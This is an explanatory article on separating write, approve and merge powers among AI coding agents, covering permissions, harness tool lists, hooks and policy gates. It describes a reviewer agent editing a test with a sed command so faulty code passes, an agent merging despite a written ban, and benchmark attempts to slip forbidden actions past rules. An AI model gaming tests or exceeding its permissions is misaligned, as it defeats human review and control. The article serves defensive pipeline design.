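# Separation of duties among AI coding agents: developer, reviewer and orchestrator roles, and how to check what each can really do

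## What separation of duties is, and how a team of coding agents works

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may carry out every step of a sensitive task. In an office, for example, the employee who requests a purchase should not also approve it. Software teams apply the rule to changes in programs that other people rely on, usually by requiring someone other than the author to approve each change before it goes in.

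AI agents now do much of this work. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit them and run programs. A team may run several at once. A developer agent writes the change, a reviewer agent judges or tests it, and an orchestrator agent assigns the work and collects the results. Whether this arrangement separates duties depends on what each agent can actually do, and an agent's name is poor evidence of that.

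### Where the rule comes from

Accountants treat the division of duties as part of internal control, the checks that an organization runs on itself. *Internal control* (Hay, 1993) quotes a 1936 American definition of "internal check and control" as the measures a company uses to protect its cash and other assets and to check the clerical side of its bookkeeping.

The current rulebook for US federal agencies is *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO tells managers to consider separating authority, custody and accounting, so that different people approve a transaction, hold the asset and record what happened to it. An employee with all three powers could take something and then falsify the record to hide the loss. GAO applies the same idea to computing. Changes to a system should go through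 a formal process of authorization, documentation, testing and independent review, and no one person should control all the critical stages. Where an organization has too few people for that, GAO expects it to design another control to reduce the risk.

UCLA's *Segregation of Duties (Preventive & Detective)*, guidance from the university's finance office, says the rule reduces the risk of mistakes and of inappropriate actions. A competent reviewer can catch mistakes even if the author is free to ignore the review, but preventing abuse requires a step that the author can neither skip nor perform alone. A compulsory sign-off from a careless reviewer still involves a second party, though it will miss many bugs. In a team of coding agents, abuse goes beyond employee dishonesty to include an agent following instructions that an attacker has planted in a file, or taking a forbidden shortcut to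 finish its task.

The standard statement of the rule for information systems is control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as SP 800-53. A minor release in August 2025 did not change AC-5. The control requires an organization to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to "define system access authorizations to support separation of duties". A written list of roles therefore meets at most the first requirement, and the organization must also set access rights that match the list.

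NIST explains AC-5 only as a guard against abuse, meant to "reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". Two parties who act together can still defeat the rule, as GAO also acknowledges. NIST also wants organizations to consider all their systems together when they set the policy, because a violation can span several of them. For example, someone's rights in the code repository and in the deployment system might each be harmless alone, but together let them ship whatever they like.

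NIST wrote AC-5 for people, and it refers to the duties "of individuals". Applying it to agents takes some care because a computer system can tell parties apart only by their credentials, such as passwords, keys and access tokens. A principal is a party that a system can distinguish by its own credential, so two agents that share a credential are one principal, even if they have different names.

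Separation of duties differs from least privilege, which NIST lists next, as AC-6, though people often confuse the two. Least privilege means giving each party only the access its task needs, and NIST explicitly extends it to processes acting on behalf of users, which describes a coding agent well. A system can follow one rule and break the other. Suppose an agent's assigned task is to write a change, approve it and release it. If the agent has only the access this task needs, it satisfies least privilege but violates separation of duties. Now suppose that a developer agent cannot approve changes and a reviewer agent cannot write them, but both can read the customer database, which neither needs. This arrangement separates their duties but violates least privilege. In practice the rules work together, since the usual way to keep an agent from performing a duty is to withhold the access that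 duty requires.

### One change, from brief to merge

Suppose a team wants its website to lock an account after five failed logins. The code is on a hosting service such as GitHub, in a repository, which stores files with their full history. The live version is on a branch named `main`. A branch is a line of work that can be changed without affecting the others.

A user gives the request to the orchestrator, which, like every agent in the pipeline, consists of a model and a harness. The harness is the program around the model, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. The model produces text. It can output a request to use a tool, but the harness has to execute that request, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains. According to Anthropic, its harness Claude Code supplies the model with file access, a shell for running commands, permission checks,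 memory, and the loop that chains one action to the next.

A tool call is one turn of that loop. The model writes a structured request, for instance to open `login.py`. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, carries it out or refuses, and returns the result as text. The model uses that result to decide what to do next, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes. The model has no direct access to the disk, so the harness can refuse any request it makes.

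The orchestrator's main tool starts other agents, called subagents. Each subagent has its own context (the text given to its model) and may have its own tools. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the main agent in Claude Code writes each subagent's task prompt, and the subagent returns only a summary of its work. So the developer receives the user's request in the orchestrator's wording, and the reviewer's findings also come back through the orchestrator.

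The brief here might be to lock the account after five failures, add a test, and leave the password-reset code alone. The developer searches the repository, opens the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests on its own machine. It saves the work on a new branch as a commit, which is a recorded snapshot with its own identifier. It then uploads the branch and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into `main`. The pull request collects the discussion, the reviews, the test results and the diff, which is a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code.

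The reviewer reads the diff and probably the surrounding files, since a five-line change to a login function can break something forty lines further down. It can return a written opinion to the orchestrator or, if it holds a suitable credential, record an approving review on GitHub. The two are easy to confuse, but GitHub can count only the recorded approval toward its own requirements.

Meanwhile, a server runs the automated tests and reports the outcome to the pull request as a status check. The repository's owners can make a check a condition of merging, which makes it a required check. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check is satisfied if its status is successful, neutral or skipped, so a pull request can meet the requirement even if the check didn't succeed.

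Owners set such conditions through branch protection, the rules that GitHub applies to important branches such as `main`. According to GitHub's *Managing protected branches*, owners can require a certain number of approving reviews or block pull requests that fail their checks. The merge gate is the full set of conditions that a change must meet before it enters a protected branch.

If the developer uploads another commit to fix a typo after the reviewer approves, the reviewer hasn't read the head commit, meaning the latest revision of the proposed change. GitHub has an optional setting that dismisses earlier approvals when new commits arrive. Without such a rule, an approval of one version can allow a different version to be merged into `main`. Approvals and test results should therefore always refer to the head commit.

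Finally somebody merges the pull request. That may be a person, the orchestrator, or an automatic rule that acts once the gate is satisfied.

### What an agent is called, what it holds and what it can do

The role names in these pipelines come from a tradition that used roles to divide labour rather than to limit any agent's power. In 2023 and 2024, two research systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, popularized organizing agents like the staff of a software company. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) describes ChatDev's agents as playing a chief executive, a programmer and a tester, and MetaGPT's as product managers and architects who had to produce requirement documents and designs before any coding began. All the agents served one user and shared information freely.

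Barrak's own experimental pipeline belongs to the same tradition. A planner proposes an answer, an executor works on it, and a critic reviews or revises the result. If the critic produces its own version, that becomes the final answer. This is a reasonable way to improve answers, and Barrak counts how often the critic repairs a wrong answer and how often it spoils a right one. It would be odd as a control, though, because the critic may rewrite the work it judges and no other agent checks the result.

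Checking whether a set of roles limits what agents can do requires distinguishing three properties of each agent. Its role label is the name and written instructions that describe what it is supposed to do. Its granted capability is the set of tools, file paths and credentials that its configuration gives it. Its effective capability is everything it can bring about through its tools, credentials and the other agents it can direct.

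Consider a reviewer in Claude Code, where a short text file defines each subagent. The instructions in this one are invented, but Anthropic gives the same list of tools to a sample agent of the same name:

```
---
name: code-reviewer
description: Read-only reviewer. Checks changes for bugs.
tools: Read, Grep, Glob, Bash
---
You are a code reviewer. Report any problems you find.
Do not edit any files.
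```

The name, the description and the closing instructions make up the role label. A model usually follows its instructions, and Claude Code's main agent uses the description to decide which jobs to hand over. But the label only influences what the model writes, and can't block a request that goes against it.

The `tools` line is an allowlist, meaning the agent can use only the tools listed there. `Read` opens files, `Grep` searches their contents and `Glob` finds them by name. The list omits `Edit` and `Write`, Claude Code's tools for changing files, so the harness will not offer them to this agent. Anthropic writes that a sample "safe-researcher" with the same four tools "can't edit files, write files, or use any MCP tools" (MCP tools are connections to outside services).

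If that is a statement about the tools named `Edit` and `Write`, it is correct. As a statement about what happens to files, it is wrong, because `Bash` is a command shell and shells can write files. Suppose the reviewer runs the new login test and it fails, since the code locks the account after fifty attempts instead of five. One command makes the failure go away:

```
sed -i 's/== 5/== 50/' test_login.py
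```

This replaces the expected number in the test with the faulty one, without the agent calling an editing tool. The file changes and the test passes unless a permission prompt, a sandbox (operating-system limits on the files and network a process can reach) or some other barrier outside the tool list prevents it. The reviewer doesn't have to search for the developer's work either. A subagent starts by default in the main conversation's working directory, so if the developer has worked there too, the reviewer's shell starts in the same directory as the files it is supposed to judge.

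A reviewer labelled "read-only" can change more than local files if it has a shell. If the machine stores a credential that can push to the repository, the reviewer can use it from the shell to add its own commit to the pull request. If the same credential can approve pull requests, the reviewer can then approve the head commit it has just written, so one agent has both made and approved a change.

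A reviewer with a shell will usually follow its instructions rather than tamper with tests, and it needs the shell to run the test suite. Anthropic's documentation defines a sample `code-reviewer` with `Bash` in one place and without it in another. Only the version without `Bash` is read-only in anything like the ordinary sense, and nobody could tell the two apart by name. Elsewhere in the same guide, Anthropic gives `Bash` to an agent meant only to read a database, and adds a script that inspects each command and blocks any that would write. The script is needed because describing an agent as "read-only" doesn't restrict what it can do.

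The gap between the access someone is given and what they can actually do is older than language models. In its AC-6 control, NIST warns that when a program runs with higher privileges than the person who starts it, that person may indirectly gain more privileges than they were assigned. An agent using a shell that holds a stored credential is in much the same position.

Agents can act through other agents, which widens the gap further. An orchestrator with no editing tool and no shell can still change any file in the repository if it can tell a developer agent to do so. An agent's effective capability therefore includes that of every agent it can direct, and of every agent those agents can direct in turn.

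We can therefore test a pipeline for separation of duties by listing the steps that take a change from idea to protected branch, then working out which steps each principal can bring about, by itself or through others. Duties are separate only if no principal can bring about every step. The reviewer above fails this test, whatever its role is called, if its shell can reach a credential that allows it to write, approve and merge changes.

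## Deciding which duties to keep apart

Applying that test requires listing the powers in a pipeline and deciding which of them no single principal should combine. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, a computer-security paper by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri whose first version appeared in 2004, suggests a sensible order of work, which is to pick the sensitive task, find the permissions needed to complete it, and then decide how many different users should have to cooperate.

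In a coding pipeline, the sensitive task is releasing a change to users. This normally requires the powers to edit the code, approve the change, merge it and deploy it (put the new version into service). Four more powers should be considered alongside these because they can be used to bypass the normal steps or hide that someone did: editing the tests or the continuous integration (CI) configuration, changing the merge rules, editing agent definitions, and writing to the audit log, which records who did what. CI refers to the server's automated tests, and its configuration determines which jobs run.

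A list organized by credential is safer than one organized by agent. It records what each key or token in the pipeline allows and which agents can reach it. It also includes people and automatic rules. If GitHub merges every approved pull request automatically, anyone who can supply the approval can cause a merge, even if no agent can merge directly.

### Which powers are dangerous together

| One party can | and can also | What can go wrong |
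|---|---|---|
| edit code | edit tests or CI configuration | It gets a faulty change to pass by weakening a test or removing the job that runs it. |
| edit code | approve | It approves its own work, and nobody else has to read it. |
| edit code | merge | It puts unreviewed code on `main`, unless the merge gate demands someone else's approval. |
| edit code | deploy | It releases a version from its own branch, so the merge gate never applies. |
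| edit code | change the merge rules | It turns off the approval requirement, merges, and turns the requirement back on. |
| edit code | edit agent definitions | It rewrites the reviewer's instructions, or gives itself more tools. |
| approve | edit tests or CI configuration | It makes a failing test pass, then approves the change on the strength of that result. |
| do any of the above | alter the audit log | It removes the evidence. |

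Some of these pairs are hard to split. A developer agent normally has to write tests for its own code, so it would be much less useful without any access to tests. But that access is risky even without an attacker. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, a guide to controls for coding agents, warns that an agent asked to fix a bug may also disable an unreliable test. A workable compromise is to let the developer add tests but require another party to approve any change to existing ones.

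GitHub offers a firmer barrier for CI configuration, which it keeps in `.github/workflows/`. According to Aviator, a company whose product merges pull requests automatically, adding or changing these files requires a separate "Workflows" permission, which a developer's token can omit. The permission covers only that folder. If a workflow runs a script stored elsewhere in the repository, a developer that can edit the script can still change what the workflow does.

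The right to edit agent definitions is easy to overlook because it looks like access to settings rather than power over an agent. *Permissions and RBAC*, from Harness, a company that sells software-delivery tools, describes a review agent with its own service account, separate from the pull request's author. That separation helps, but anyone who can edit repositories in a "space" (Harness' term for a group of repositories) can also edit the review settings for all of them. A developer agent with that right could change how the reviewer works without using the reviewer's credential. GitHub likewise warns that a single misconfigured policy or shared agent definition can have wide effects.

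The problem is worse when the definitions are files in the repository, because a pull request can include new instructions for its reviewer. The reviewer should load its definition from the protected branch, never from the branch it is reviewing.

Every agent's actions have to produce entries in the audit log, but the agents should not be able to change or delete those entries. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a design in which a planner drafts actions, a policy gate rules on them, an executor carries out the permitted ones and an auditor reviews the log. The governed agent cannot write to the gate, its policy file or the log. Jing assumes that the agent itself may be the adversary, which is the right assumption for deciding where to keep a log.

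### The k-principal rule

Li and colleagues state separation of duties as a condition that a program can check. Take a set of n permissions, {p1, …, pn}, that together are enough to complete the sensitive task. Choose a number k, greater than 1 and no greater than n. The system is safe if no k − 1 users together hold all n permissions, so that completing the task takes at least k of them. For agents, "users" should mean principals. If P(u) stands for the permissions of principal u, then every choice of k − 1 principals must satisfy:

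```
P(u1) ∪ ... ∪ P(u(k-1))  does not contain all of  {p1, ..., pn}
```

When k is 2, this is the pipeline test already described: no single principal may hold the whole set.

If `main` accepts a change only after one approval, the task needs the powers to write, approve and merge. In this example, k = 2 and the pipeline has a developer, a reviewer and a third agent that merges.

| Arrangement | Developer | Reviewer | Merger | Result for k = 2 |
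|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own credential and one power | write | approve | merge | Passes |
| The reviewer's shell can reach a token that can push and merge | write | write, approve, merge | merge | Fails, because the reviewer holds all three |
| All three agents share one account | write, approve, merge | write, approve, merge | write, approve, merge | Fails, because there is only one principal |

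The role labels are the same in all three rows, and the tool lists could be too, so only the credentials distinguish them. The first row applies only if no orchestrator can direct all three agents, because an orchestrator that could would effectively hold all three powers.

Choosing which permissions to include in the set matters as much as choosing k. If `main` doesn't require an approval, writing and merging are enough to complete the task, so the set should be {write, merge}. Otherwise, a developer with both powers would pass the three-power check and could still merge unreviewed work. If merging is automatic, an agent that can write and approve also passes because it doesn't hold the merge power, but the automatic rule will merge whatever it approves. An additional rule on {write, approve} is needed in that case, again with k = 2.

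Li and colleagues combine rules in the same way. In their example, a company orders goods, checks the invoice, confirms delivery and pays. One rule requires at least three people across the four steps, and another requires that nobody can both order and pay. In their example, Alice can confirm delivery and pay, while Bob can order and check invoices. Together they can complete all four steps, so the three-person rule fails.

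Li and colleagues prove that checking such rules is coNP-complete in general. Roughly, this means that a violation is easy to confirm once someone has named the offending group, but nobody knows a method that quickly rules out violations in every large system. This hardly matters for a coding pipeline. The obvious method is to check every group of k − 1 principals, and its running time grows exponentially only in k. With ten principals, a program has to check ten permission sets for k = 2 and 45 pairs for k = 3.

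A common alternative is to make certain roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody can be both a developer and a reviewer. This doesn't guarantee separation, because if someone gives the reviewer role all three permissions, a reviewer holds them all without needing another role. Li and colleagues show that checking whether a set of role exclusions guarantees separation is coNP-complete even for k = 2, where checking permissions directly is easy. For a small pipeline, the direct check is the better choice, though someone has to repeat it whenever a credential or permission changes.

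The harder part is getting the permission sets right. Li and colleagues assume that holding one permission never brings another with it, which is false of coding agents. An agent that can change the merge rules can soon merge, and one that can edit agent definitions may be able to give itself any tool that a definition can grant. Designers should add these implied powers to each principal's set before they run the check, because otherwise its result will be wrong even if the calculation is correct.

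### Never both, or never both on the same change

There are two ways to keep a pair of powers apart. Under static separation, a principal never holds both, so a developer's credential cannot approve anything and a reviewer's cannot write code. Under dynamic separation, a principal may hold both powers but may not use them on the same change, so an agent might write one pull request and review another.

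Static separation is easier to check, because it only requires looking at the permissions. Dynamic separation requires a record of who did what on each change, which the system has to check before allowing the next step, but it lets a team use a pool of interchangeable agents that review each other's work. Static separation makes sense for powers that a coding agent should never need, such as changing the merge rules or deleting log entries, while dynamic separation is worth considering for writing and reviewing.

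GitHub already applies a dynamic rule. According to Colony's *GitHub App Setup Guide*, the manual for a system that runs a team of coding agents, GitHub rejects a review with the message "cannot approve your own pull request" when the developer and the reviewer share an identity. The reviewer then posts an ordinary comment, and a person has to approve. So the shared account in the table above fails the static rule, but GitHub would still block it at the approval step if the branch requires approval.

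A rule that applies only to a pull request's author doesn't cover an agent that adds commits to a pull request another account opened, even though that agent wrote part of the code. The system needs to track who pushed the code as well as who opened the pull request.

Static separation can also fail over time. Li and colleagues give the example of Bob, who places an order, loses the permission to order, and then receives the permission to authorize payments. He never holds both permissions at once, but he can now authorize payment for his own order. Similarly, a developer agent can approve its own pull requests if a team makes it a reviewer while they are still open. The team should close those requests first, or keep a history of the agent's work and use it to bar the agent from approving them.

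Some access-control systems forbid a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same session. This common restriction is not dynamic separation because, as Li and colleagues point out, the user can finish one session, start another in the other role, and complete the task alone. They regard it as a form of least privilege, since it limits the powers in use at any one moment. The distinction is especially relevant to agents because new sessions are quick and easy to start. A harness can start an agent as a developer, end the session, and start it again a second later as a reviewer on the same credential.

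The same caution applies to giving an agent tools one step at a time, as *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends. In the paper's example, an agent has only a calculator while it works out a total, and receives the email tool only when it is time to send the result. Text planted in the data for the calculation therefore can't make the agent send an email during that step. But if one agent receives the editing tool at step one, the approval tool at step four and the merge tool at step five, it still carries out the whole task.

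### What counts as a different party

Two people have separate identities and usually separate opinions, but two AI agents may have neither. A team that wants "someone else" to check a change could start a new session, use another model, issue another credential or ask a person. These options provide quite different kinds of separation.

Independence of authority is different from independence of judgement. Two parties have independent authority if neither can carry out the other's step or force the other to carry it out. They have independent judgement if they are unlikely to make the same mistake.

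| The second party is | Independent authority? | Independent judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| A new session with the same model and credential | No | A little, because it starts without the author's conversation |
| Another model with the same credential | No | Probably more |
| The same model with another credential | Yes, if neither agent can reach the other's credential or direct the other | No more than a new session provides |
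| A person with their own account | Yes, if no agent can use that account | Yes, if the person really examines the change |

AWS's guide, which is mostly about judgement, states that the agent that wrote the code should not review it, and that a separate session helps to avoid self-confirmation. It recommends a different model where practical, because two sessions of the same model can share blind spots. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest that an automated verifier, which inspects a plan before another agent executes it, should use a different prompt, persona or model from the planner. These are sensible ways to catch more mistakes, but none of them creates a new principal, so a reviewer that runs on a different model but uses the developer's token does not increase the k count.

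Giving the reviewer its own credential does not improve its reviews. Two copies of one model with separate accounts count as two principals, but both may miss the same bug or obey the same malicious comment in the code. Their authority may not be independent either. Jing quotes an industry analysis arguing that separation of duties works because people cannot approve their own requests, whereas agents can, "by routing through each other". If a developer agent can send the reviewer a message that reliably produces an approval, the developer effectively has the power to approve.

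A person is usually the strongest second party. But many developers run agents under their own accounts. If the agent pushes code with Maria's token, the system treats Maria and the agent as one principal, so her approval doesn't register as a second party's. Giving the agent its own account fixes the records, but Maria still chose the task and may have steered the work, so she has some of an author's reasons to like the result. Her approval may be enough for a routine change, but another person should approve changes to login or payment code. Human attention is also limited, and AWS warns that reviewers start to approve by reflex if every change goes to a person.

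A rule that only counts principals can't require at least one of them to be human, since two agents with separate accounts satisfy k = 2. Wang and Li study policies that specify the qualifications of the people involved as well as their number. A pipeline could likewise require two principals for ordinary changes and two, including a person, for sensitive ones.

### How published designs divide the powers

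Benkovich and Valkov (2026) gave their agents separate roles to reproduce how an engineering team works. Other designs separate roles to limit what each agent can do.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has the simplest division of duties. According to GitHub, the agent can push to only one branch, and it cannot mark its own draft pull request as ready for review, approve a pull request or merge one. A person has to review and merge the work, so the agent holds only one of the three powers, pushing code.

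Ellipsis, which runs review agents, has its platform post the reviewer's findings instead of letting the reviewer post them, so the reviewer can work with a read-only token. An attacker who takes control of this reviewer can make it give a misleading review, but can't use its token to push code.

Duties are harder to divide when a pipeline can run without a person in the loop, as Colony can. Colony can use two GitHub identities: `colony-coder` for the agents that analyse and write code, and `colony-ops` for those that plan, review and merge. GitHub bans self-approval, so with a single identity a person had to step in. With two, the reviewer's approval comes from a different account than the code, so GitHub accepts it and Colony can merge automatically. The guide states that removing the person is the purpose of this setup. Whether it makes the pipeline safer depends on how good the reviewer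 is and whether the two identities really stay apart.

One agent, Colony's Merger, uses both identities. It rebases and force-pushes with the coder's credentials, which replays the commits on top of the latest `main` and overwrites the branch. It then merges with the other identity. The Merger can therefore write code with one identity and approve it with the other. We should count it as one party, so it fails the rule for k = 2.

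A proposal for developing AWS's sample platform for background coding agents goes further and assigns credentials by type of work:

| Work | Minimum credentials |
|---|---|
| Planning | Write access to issues, read-only access to the repository |
| Implementation | Write access to the repository and the right to open pull requests, but no merging |
| Review | The right to post reviews, but no pushing |
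| Deployment | A separate deployment key, usable only after an approval |

The proposal also grades actions by risk. Ordinary edits need passing tests and a review by another party. Changes to CI configuration or security settings need two approvers other than the author, at least one of them human, as well as an administrator's approval. Only administrators may change branch protection, and no agent may delete a protected branch or overwrite its history. These are good choices, and they guard against several of the dangerous pairs of duties that a simple developer-and-reviewer split still allows.

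But GitHub's permissions don't separate duties the way this table does. According to GitHub's documentation, a token needs write access to "Contents" to merge a pull request, and the same permission lets it push code. Permissions alone therefore can't give a token "write access to the repository, but no merging". The proposal also lets reviewers merge, so they would need permission to push. Colony's tables have the same problem. They assign merging to `colony-ops` but give it only read access to contents, which isn't enough according to GitHub's documentation. Granting write access would fix this, but the reviewing identity could then write, approve and merge.

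Judged by its token, an ordinary developer agent also fails the static rule. According to Colony's guide, the "Pull requests" permission covers both opening pull requests and posting reviews. An agent that pushes code and opens its own pull requests needs this permission as well as the one for pushing code, and together they allow it to write, approve and merge. Only GitHub's ban on self-approval and the protection on `main` stop it from completing the task alone.

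One remedy is to have a separate program open the pull request, so that the developer's token needs no "Pull requests" permission. The merging account doesn't need it either, because GitHub requires only "Contents" for a merge. The reviewer needs write access to pull requests but only read access to contents. The developer and the merger can then each push and merge but not approve, while the reviewer can approve but not push or merge. No agent can do all three, provided that `main` requires an approval and each agent can reach only its own token.

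## Enforcing a role's limits outside its prompt

A plan that divides writing, approving and merging among several agents needs a way to keep each agent to its part. The limit can be set in the prompt, the list of tools, rules about individual commands, a policy gate that decides on each action, the operating system, or the server that checks credentials. This order runs only roughly from weakest to strongest, because an operating-system sandbox protects the machine while credential checks protect the repository. Most pipelines need both.

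### Instructions in the prompt

*Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes Whelk, a software project with one human member, where a model co-authored 1,551 of the first 2,364 commits. Grazier gave the agents two written rules. One banned comments in the code, but within seven weeks the agents had added about 1,200. The other banned agents from merging, but an agent merged a change on 24 September 2026. Grazier argues that agents follow a written rule until they have a good local reason to break it, which they can usually find.

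One bad merge doesn't show how often this happens. Jing ran a larger test, giving three models (claude-opus-5, deepseek-v4.1-flash and gpt-6-astra) a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model then judged 150 cases, five times each. The models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations (349 of 447 usable answers) and 94.7% of the attempts to get a forbidden action past the rules. Five runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even at the setting that makes a model's output least random.

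In the 78.1% figure, Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would grant its own request. But the prompt told the models to seek approval, so some of those answers were just following instructions. A pipeline would do better than this figure suggests if it treats an unanswered request as refused, but not if it lets the agent continue without an answer.

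Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, describes instructions as advisory, and permission rules, sandboxing and operating-system isolation as enforced. Soldani considers confusing the two the most common cause of loss of control. Instructions are still worth writing because they take little effort and a reviewer needs to know what to look for. But they don't block anything the agent's tools and credentials allow, so important limits should be set elsewhere.

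### Tool lists

Outside the prompt, the harness can limit a role with a tool list. In Claude Code, a subagent's definition can include an allowlist, `tools`, and a denylist, `disallowedTools`. If it has both, Anthropic explains, the harness removes the denied tools first and then applies the allowlist to what remains.

An allowlist is the safer choice. An agent with only `disallowedTools: Write, Edit` keeps the shell and every tool from outside services, including services connected later. If a designer forgets to include a tool in an allowlist, the agent only lacks something it needs. An allowlist entry can still be broader than it looks. `mcp__github__*` gives an agent every tool from a connected GitHub server, so the allowlist for a reviewer that only needs to read issues should name each reading tool.

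A similar name can mean something quite different. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* covers the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building programs on the same harness, where an option called `allowed_tools` approves tools in advance without removing the others. The SDK checks each request in this order:

1. Hooks, which are programs that can refuse a call.
2. Deny rules.
3. The permission mode, which sets the general policy.
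4. Allow rules, including `allowed_tools`.
5. A function supplied by the developer of the program, which makes the final decision.

In `bypassPermissions` mode, the third step approves everything that reaches it, so an agent with `allowed_tools=["Read"]` can still edit files and run commands. For a locked-down agent, Anthropic recommends combining `allowed_tools` with `dontAsk` mode, which refuses anything not on the list. Deny rules are checked earlier and apply in every mode.

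The sample Codex reviewer in OpenAI's *Subagents* has a sandbox setting instead of a tool list. Its definition sets `sandbox_mode = "read-only"`, which restricts what the agent's commands can do to files, although a setting changed in the parent session can override it.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) compares several harnesses, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The table combines that comparison with documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI.

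| Harness | How a definition can limit a role | What blocks a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | An allowlist or denylist of tools | The harness withholds the tool, and a hook can refuse a call |
| Codex | A sandbox mode, such as read-only | The operating system stops the command from writing |
| Cursor | Rules that apply to certain files, and a choice of connected services | A hook can refuse a shell command before it runs |
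| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | A list of tools in the agent's file | Nothing at the configuration layer, according to Madatha |

Madatha also lists Codex as having no enforcement, which conflicts with OpenAI's documentation. This is probably because the comparison covers `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions, while the sandbox setting goes in a custom agent's own file. Madatha calls the comparison approximate, and these formats change quickly. It is safest to assume that a tool list only describes the role until someone has seen the harness block a forbidden call.

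A tool list takes a minute to write and keeps an agent from using any tool not on it. But if the list includes a shell, it can't limit what the agent does in that shell.

### Refusing a bad definition at installation

Few teams declare any limits. Madatha searched 6,145 agent configuration files in public GitHub repositories and found declared permissions in 31, about 0.5%, compared with a third of the workflow files for GitHub's own automation. The search relied on fragile text patterns, so the 0.5% is rough, but the gap is large.

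Madatha's answer is a system called Rel(AI)Build, which keeps approved agent definitions in a central registry and converts them into the formats of seven harnesses. Each agent belongs to one of five permission tiers:

| Tier | Intended work | Files | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readonly` | Exploration and review | Read and search | No |
| `scribe` | Documentation and scanning | Read, and write within declared paths | No |
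| `operations` | Git, CI and deployment | Read and write | Yes |
| `specialist` | Coding and analysis | Read and write | Yes |
| `orchestrator` | Top-level coordination | Unrestricted | Yes |

The converter compares the tools a definition requests with the tools its tier permits. If a `readonly` agent requests a shell, the conversion fails and the definition never reaches the harness. Ordinary code makes this decision, so persuasive text in a prompt cannot change it. The installer also computes each definition's hash, a short fingerprint of its content, and stops if the hash differs from the one in the registry, which means the definition has changed since it was recorded.

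In tests, the system rejected all 15 over-privileged definitions and all 10 altered files, and its command filter caught all 20 forbidden commands. Madatha acknowledges that these results show only that the detectors catch inputs built to trigger them. They don't measure how the system performs in real projects.

An installation check can guarantee that a definition lists the right tools, but the harness still has to enforce the definition when the agent runs. Also, no tier suits a reviewer that runs tests, because neither `readonly` nor `scribe` includes a shell, and every tier with a shell also allows writing. A team would have to make the reviewer a `specialist`, the same tier as the developer, and separate the two by other means.

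### Rules about single commands

If an agent must have a shell, the harness can at least inspect each command before running it. In Claude Code, a deny rule in the settings file, such as `Bash(git push *)`, blocks commands that match the pattern. Anthropic says this rule applies to the main conversation and all subagents, so it can't stop the reviewer from pushing while letting the developer push in the same session. Putting the pattern in the reviewer's `disallowedTools` doesn't help either, because Claude Code then removes the reviewer's whole shell.

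A rule for one role needs a hook in that agent's definition. Before each command runs, the harness passes the proposed call to a script, which extracts the command and examines it. If the script exits with code 2, the harness blocks the call and shows the agent the script's error message. For example, the script that guards Anthropic's database reader searches for words such as `INSERT` and `DELETE`.

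A hook can fail silently and let the command run, as happens on macOS and Linux when its script isn't marked as executable. Madatha's system installs a hook in Cursor with the setting `failClosed: true`, which blocks the command if the check itself breaks. OpenAI's Codex has rules for commands that need to run outside the sandbox. Based on a command's opening words, a rule can allow it, forbid it or ask a person first.

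All these rules check a command's text, which may show little about what the command does. For example, `pytest test_login.py` runs whatever code the developer put in the test file, so a rule that lets the reviewer run the tests also lets it run the developer's code with the reviewer's access. Command rules are good at preventing accidents, such as an unintended push, but weak against hostile code in the repository or an agent that is looking for a way around them. They also need upkeep, since every new build tool may require a new rule.

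### A policy gate outside the model

A policy gate is a separate program that checks each action before another program can carry it out. The most thoroughly measured example is Jing's design, which has a planner, gate, executor and auditor. Its gate can allow an action, deny it or ask a person, and it denies the action if nobody answers in time.

The planner can submit an action as a structured record that names the operation, the full file path and the arguments. The gate can then check each field without interpreting shell text. The system is fairly small, with 1,635 lines of Python and 17 policy rules.

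#### Approvals that cover exact bytes and work once

Suppose an agent proposes a script that clears a temporary folder, and the gate approves it. If the approval covers only the description of the task, as it did in Jing's first version, the agent can replace the script before the executor runs it.

In the corrected version, the gate computes a hash of the script's exact bytes and stores it with the approval. The executor computes the hash again just before running the script, and refuses to run it if the two hashes differ. A pull request needs the same protection, so its approval should refer to the head commit.

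Each approval also works only once. Otherwise an agent could get permission to clear a folder today and use it again next week, when the folder holds something important. The executor records that it has used the approval. If a separate clean-up step recorded the use and failed, the approval would stay valid without anyone noticing.

Checking the bytes before execution raised the block rate for attacks on the approval process from 61.3% to 90.3% across 31 cases. Making approvals single-use raised the block rate for reuse attempts from 77.8% to 100%.

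#### What the benchmark found

Jing built a benchmark of 313 cases:

- 54 ordinary tasks
- 74 openly dangerous operations
- 122 attempts to get a forbidden action past the rules
- 31 attacks on the approval process
- 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file

Eight variants of the system faced this benchmark, from direct execution with no checks to the full deployed design. The main measure is the success rate of the attempts to get past the rules. It covers 117 of the 122, because the other five could not have run on any system. Five of the variants are directly comparable:

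| Variant | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% |
| Gate that matches the text of commands | 43.6% |
| Full four-role design | 30.8% |
| Full design, with a check of the exact bytes | 30.8% |
| Full design, with the byte check and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The gate alone still let through 30.8% of the attacks. The last step added only the sandbox, which cut this to 7.7%. The byte check made no difference here because it guards against a different problem.

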